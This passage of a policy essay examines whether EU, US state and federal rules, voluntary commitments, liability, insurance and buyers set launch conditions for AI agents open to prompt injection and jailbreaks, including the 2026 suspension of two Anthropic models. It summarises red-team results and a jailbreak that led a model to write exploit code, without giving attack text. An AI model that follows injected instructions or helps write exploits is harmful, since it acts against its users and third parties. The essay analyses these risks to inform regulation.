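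A company could argue that "known" refers to individual flaws, not to a whole class of vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had its own entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Microsoft fixed it. On this view, Copilot then had no known flaw of that kind, although researchers could expect to find another.

The problem with this argument is that a good red team turns unknown flaws into known ones. With safeguards on, Anthropic's testers got at least one injection to work against Claude Opus 4.8 in five of 129 browser environments, and each is a specific attack the company can repeat. If they all count as known flaws, a company that tests thoroughly faces more legal risk than one that barely tests. The Act reduces this problem by requiring regular testing, but it doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be.

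A manufacturer could also argue that its safeguards make the flaw impossible to exploit in practice. That would be plausible for Claude Opus 5 in the browser, where no attack succeeded in auto mode. It would be much less plausible for coding, where the stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once in every test scenario.

The remaining argument relies on the risk assessment. Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a guide from a compliance vendor, notes that the Act does not require a product to be free from all vulnerabilities. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's annotated copy, defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a spending cap and an approval step leave too little risk to matter. The Act also calls for measures that limit the impact of an incident, which supports this argument. A regulator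 might reply that the risk assessment determines which requirements are relevant to a product, but does not permit a company to ship a product with a vulnerability it knows about.

The risk argument probably has the best chance, because the literal reading would ban almost every general agent, while the Act's stated aim is for products to reach the market with fewer vulnerabilities. The argument is stronger for a shopping agent with a $200 spending limit than for one that reads strangers' emails and can write to anyone. The Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026. Jones Day notes that it is not binding, although the authorities will probably consult it. Until the authorities or a court apply the rule to an agent, a careful manufacturer has to plan for both readings.

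### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, sets a launch condition for "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications, such as the CV sorter. The maker has to ensure the sorter is resilient against outsiders who try to alter its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make a model err. The maker must also judge the residual risk acceptable before selling it.

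This is a real condition, but it requires appropriate mitigation, not a fix. The maker is the first to judge what risk is acceptable, while applicants bear much of that risk. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for systems like this one. An ordinary email or shopping agent is not high-risk under the Act.

The Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its "systemic" risks acceptable, and to use safeguards robust enough against jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

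The Code lets a regulator examine a company's own framework and makes launch conditional, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so it would rarely apply to a hijacked inbox.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company with a strict framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. It can reduce that risk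 by loosening the conditions in its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's law, requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents.

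Both laws concern catastrophes. SB 53's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A mass hijack of payment agents might cause that much damage, but neither law would stop a company from launching an agent that lets attackers steal from its users.

### The Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise with firmer wording than either state law. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This condition on deployment has no exception for competition.

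It also has no judge and no penalty, and each company sets its own thresholds. Several of the 16 had still not published a framework a year after their deadline. OpenAI later allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor. Anthropic's 2026 policy promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. Companies have since held models back, but they cited their own frameworks and tests as the reason. The summit's main effect was probably to spread the practice of writing frameworks, some of which the Code of Practice and the state laws now make enforceable.

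| Rule | Does it set a launch condition? | Who judges first? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, from December 2027 | The manufacturer, or an independent body for some products | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, if higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually the maker | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Yes for those who sign the Code, on their own criteria | The developer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, if higher |
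| California's SB 53 | No; publish and follow | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; publish and follow | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Seoul commitments | Yes, on the company's own thresholds | The developer | None |

Some of these fines would influence a company's decision far more than others. A $1 million fine is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's reduced forecast of $1.4 billion in 2025 revenue from agents. The 2.5% fine could reach $500 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. EU authorities can also order a product off the market, which removes the reason for breaking the rule.

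### The US interventions of 2026

The US government intervened more forcefully than any of these laws had, without a published condition. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were "covered frontier models".

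The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also help choose those partners. Under a further clause, none of this could be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

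On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg report in News Times, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

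The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

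The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

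On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and launched a preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer or to be limited to around 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default".

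After further government tests, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given the "green light". A White House official replied that no permission was required or granted, and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

### Which flaw did the government name?

Lutnick's letter named none. He cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but did not explain why these two models needed controls. Kessler later told Congress only that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". The German broadcaster DW links officials' concerns to the models' ability to find vulnerabilities in software, a capability rather than a flaw in the product.

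Anthropic gave the more specific explanation. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, says the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, for which it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. None of these accounts mentions prompt injection.

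Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, and the government has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

The company also argued that a general standard of recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop every new frontier release, because nobody can make a model fully resistant. Such a standard would require a fix, but the government accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Other jailbreaks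 were still possible when Fable 5 went back on sale.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed a scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily people can find it

A recall rule could set a score on such a scale at which a model must come off the market. The June order set no such threshold, so a company could not have worked out beforehand whether its model was at risk.

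### Licensing in practice

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *Baffling* (2026), which also raises the question of how the administration will enforce a voluntary process.

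Kessler had given part of the answer in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists questions the secrecy leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

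The White House denies that it grants permission, and OpenAI did agree to its request. But such a request is hard to refuse when the same government has just forced a rival to withdraw two models. Conner's description therefore seems to fit how the system works, though not its legal form. The legal site Just Security argues that the order could not have created a permit system without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Export controls rest on a statute, which may be why the government used them.

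These events show that a government can hold back a finished product within hours, even one from a leading company. They are a poor model for a deployment condition because the requirement, the evidence and the rule for changing either were all secret or unwritten. Companies could not prepare, and outsiders could not check whether the government treated companies alike. Conner thinks an administration could use such a power to favour one company. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a clear and transparent process set by statute.

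### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for the harm a launch causes, even if no one set a condition beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting an email agent send messages earns a company $20 million a year and costs other people $52 million. If the company pays none of those losses, it will launch. If it must pay all of them, it will withdraw the feature or add limits until the losses fall below $20 million, and it can choose the cheapest limits. But if only one victim in four can prove a claim, the company expects to pay $13 million, and launching is profitable again. Proof is a serious obstacle because a person whose medical letter leaks may never learn that an agent sent it.

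New EU product liability rules cover products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that science could not have revealed the defect at the time. That defence would fail for prompt injection, because manufacturers have described the flaw themselves. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, but not leaks of private email or purely financial losses. They therefore exclude much of the harm from a hijacked agent, although data protection law may cover some of it.

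An insurer can demand a spending limit or an independent test before it agrees to cover losses caused by an AI system. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links cover to a standard that includes outside testing against attacks on agents. Larger insurers have been more wary. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. One worry was that a single model's failure could cause thousands of claims at once. If insurers exclude the risk, a large company can still launch and bear any losses itself, but a cautious customer may decide not to buy.

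### Buyers who refuse

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised corporate security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its analysts worried that prompt injections could make an agent act against its user, and that browsers would send sensitive pages to the maker's servers. They allowed small pilots on low-risk tasks whose results staff could easily check and reverse. Customers who follow the advice set their own condition on deployment, with the pilot exception as an interim rule.

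Buyers can remove the advantage of launching first by refusing to buy products that lack a safeguard. If large customers will buy only an agent that cannot write to new recipients after reading a stranger's message, a company that launches early without this restriction loses those sales to a rival that has it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, EU countries may not add their own security requirements for selling a product that complies with the Act, but any buyer, public or private, may set stricter ones for its own purchases.

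This protects employees of organisations with a security department. It does little for someone who installs an agent at home, and nothing for the friend whose messages are in that person's inbox. Companies that block AI browsers may also start allowing them once their competitors' staff seem to work faster with them.

### Frozen standards, large firms and borders

Critics of binding rules worry that a law will lock in a poor standard. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, by a historian of cybersecurity, criticizes the Act for unworkable mandates and outdated assumptions, and calls for a simpler successor that makes more use of existing standards. The worry is reasonable for prompt injection. If a 2023 law had required a particular filter, companies might still have to run it after attackers had learned to beat it.

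The Act sets goals in technology-neutral terms, which is meant to avoid this but leaves it unclear what "known" and "exploitable" mean for an agent. A rule about what an agent may do should stay useful longer than a rule about attack rates. For example, a ban on unapproved transfers above a set amount would still make sense after a new kind of injection appeared, and a regulator could drop it once someone found a fix.

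Rules can also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and testers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a worse case, where much of the industry does not know the thresholds. Publishing them would solve that part of the problem. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as SB 53 does through its revenue limit. But an exemption based on size works better for rare catastrophes from the largest models than for prompt injection, because a small company's email agent can leak an inbox just as thoroughly as a large company's. For agents, a simple limit in code would be fairer to small firms than an expensive test.

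The last objection is that a country's rules don't bind developers abroad. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the US framework relies on companies wanting the government's favor, and that "China doesn't care about that". The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download after release. If the aim is to keep hacking skills from criminals, a single foreign model without safeguards can defeat the rule even if every American company obeys it.

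The objection is much weaker for prompt injection. An agent with this flaw mainly endangers its own users and the people who deal with them, so a country that keeps it off its market protects its residents even if other countries allow it. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so foreign competitors gain no advantage there by ignoring it. Some people will still download an unguarded agent from abroad and expose themselves and their correspondents, but this does not make compliant agents less safe.
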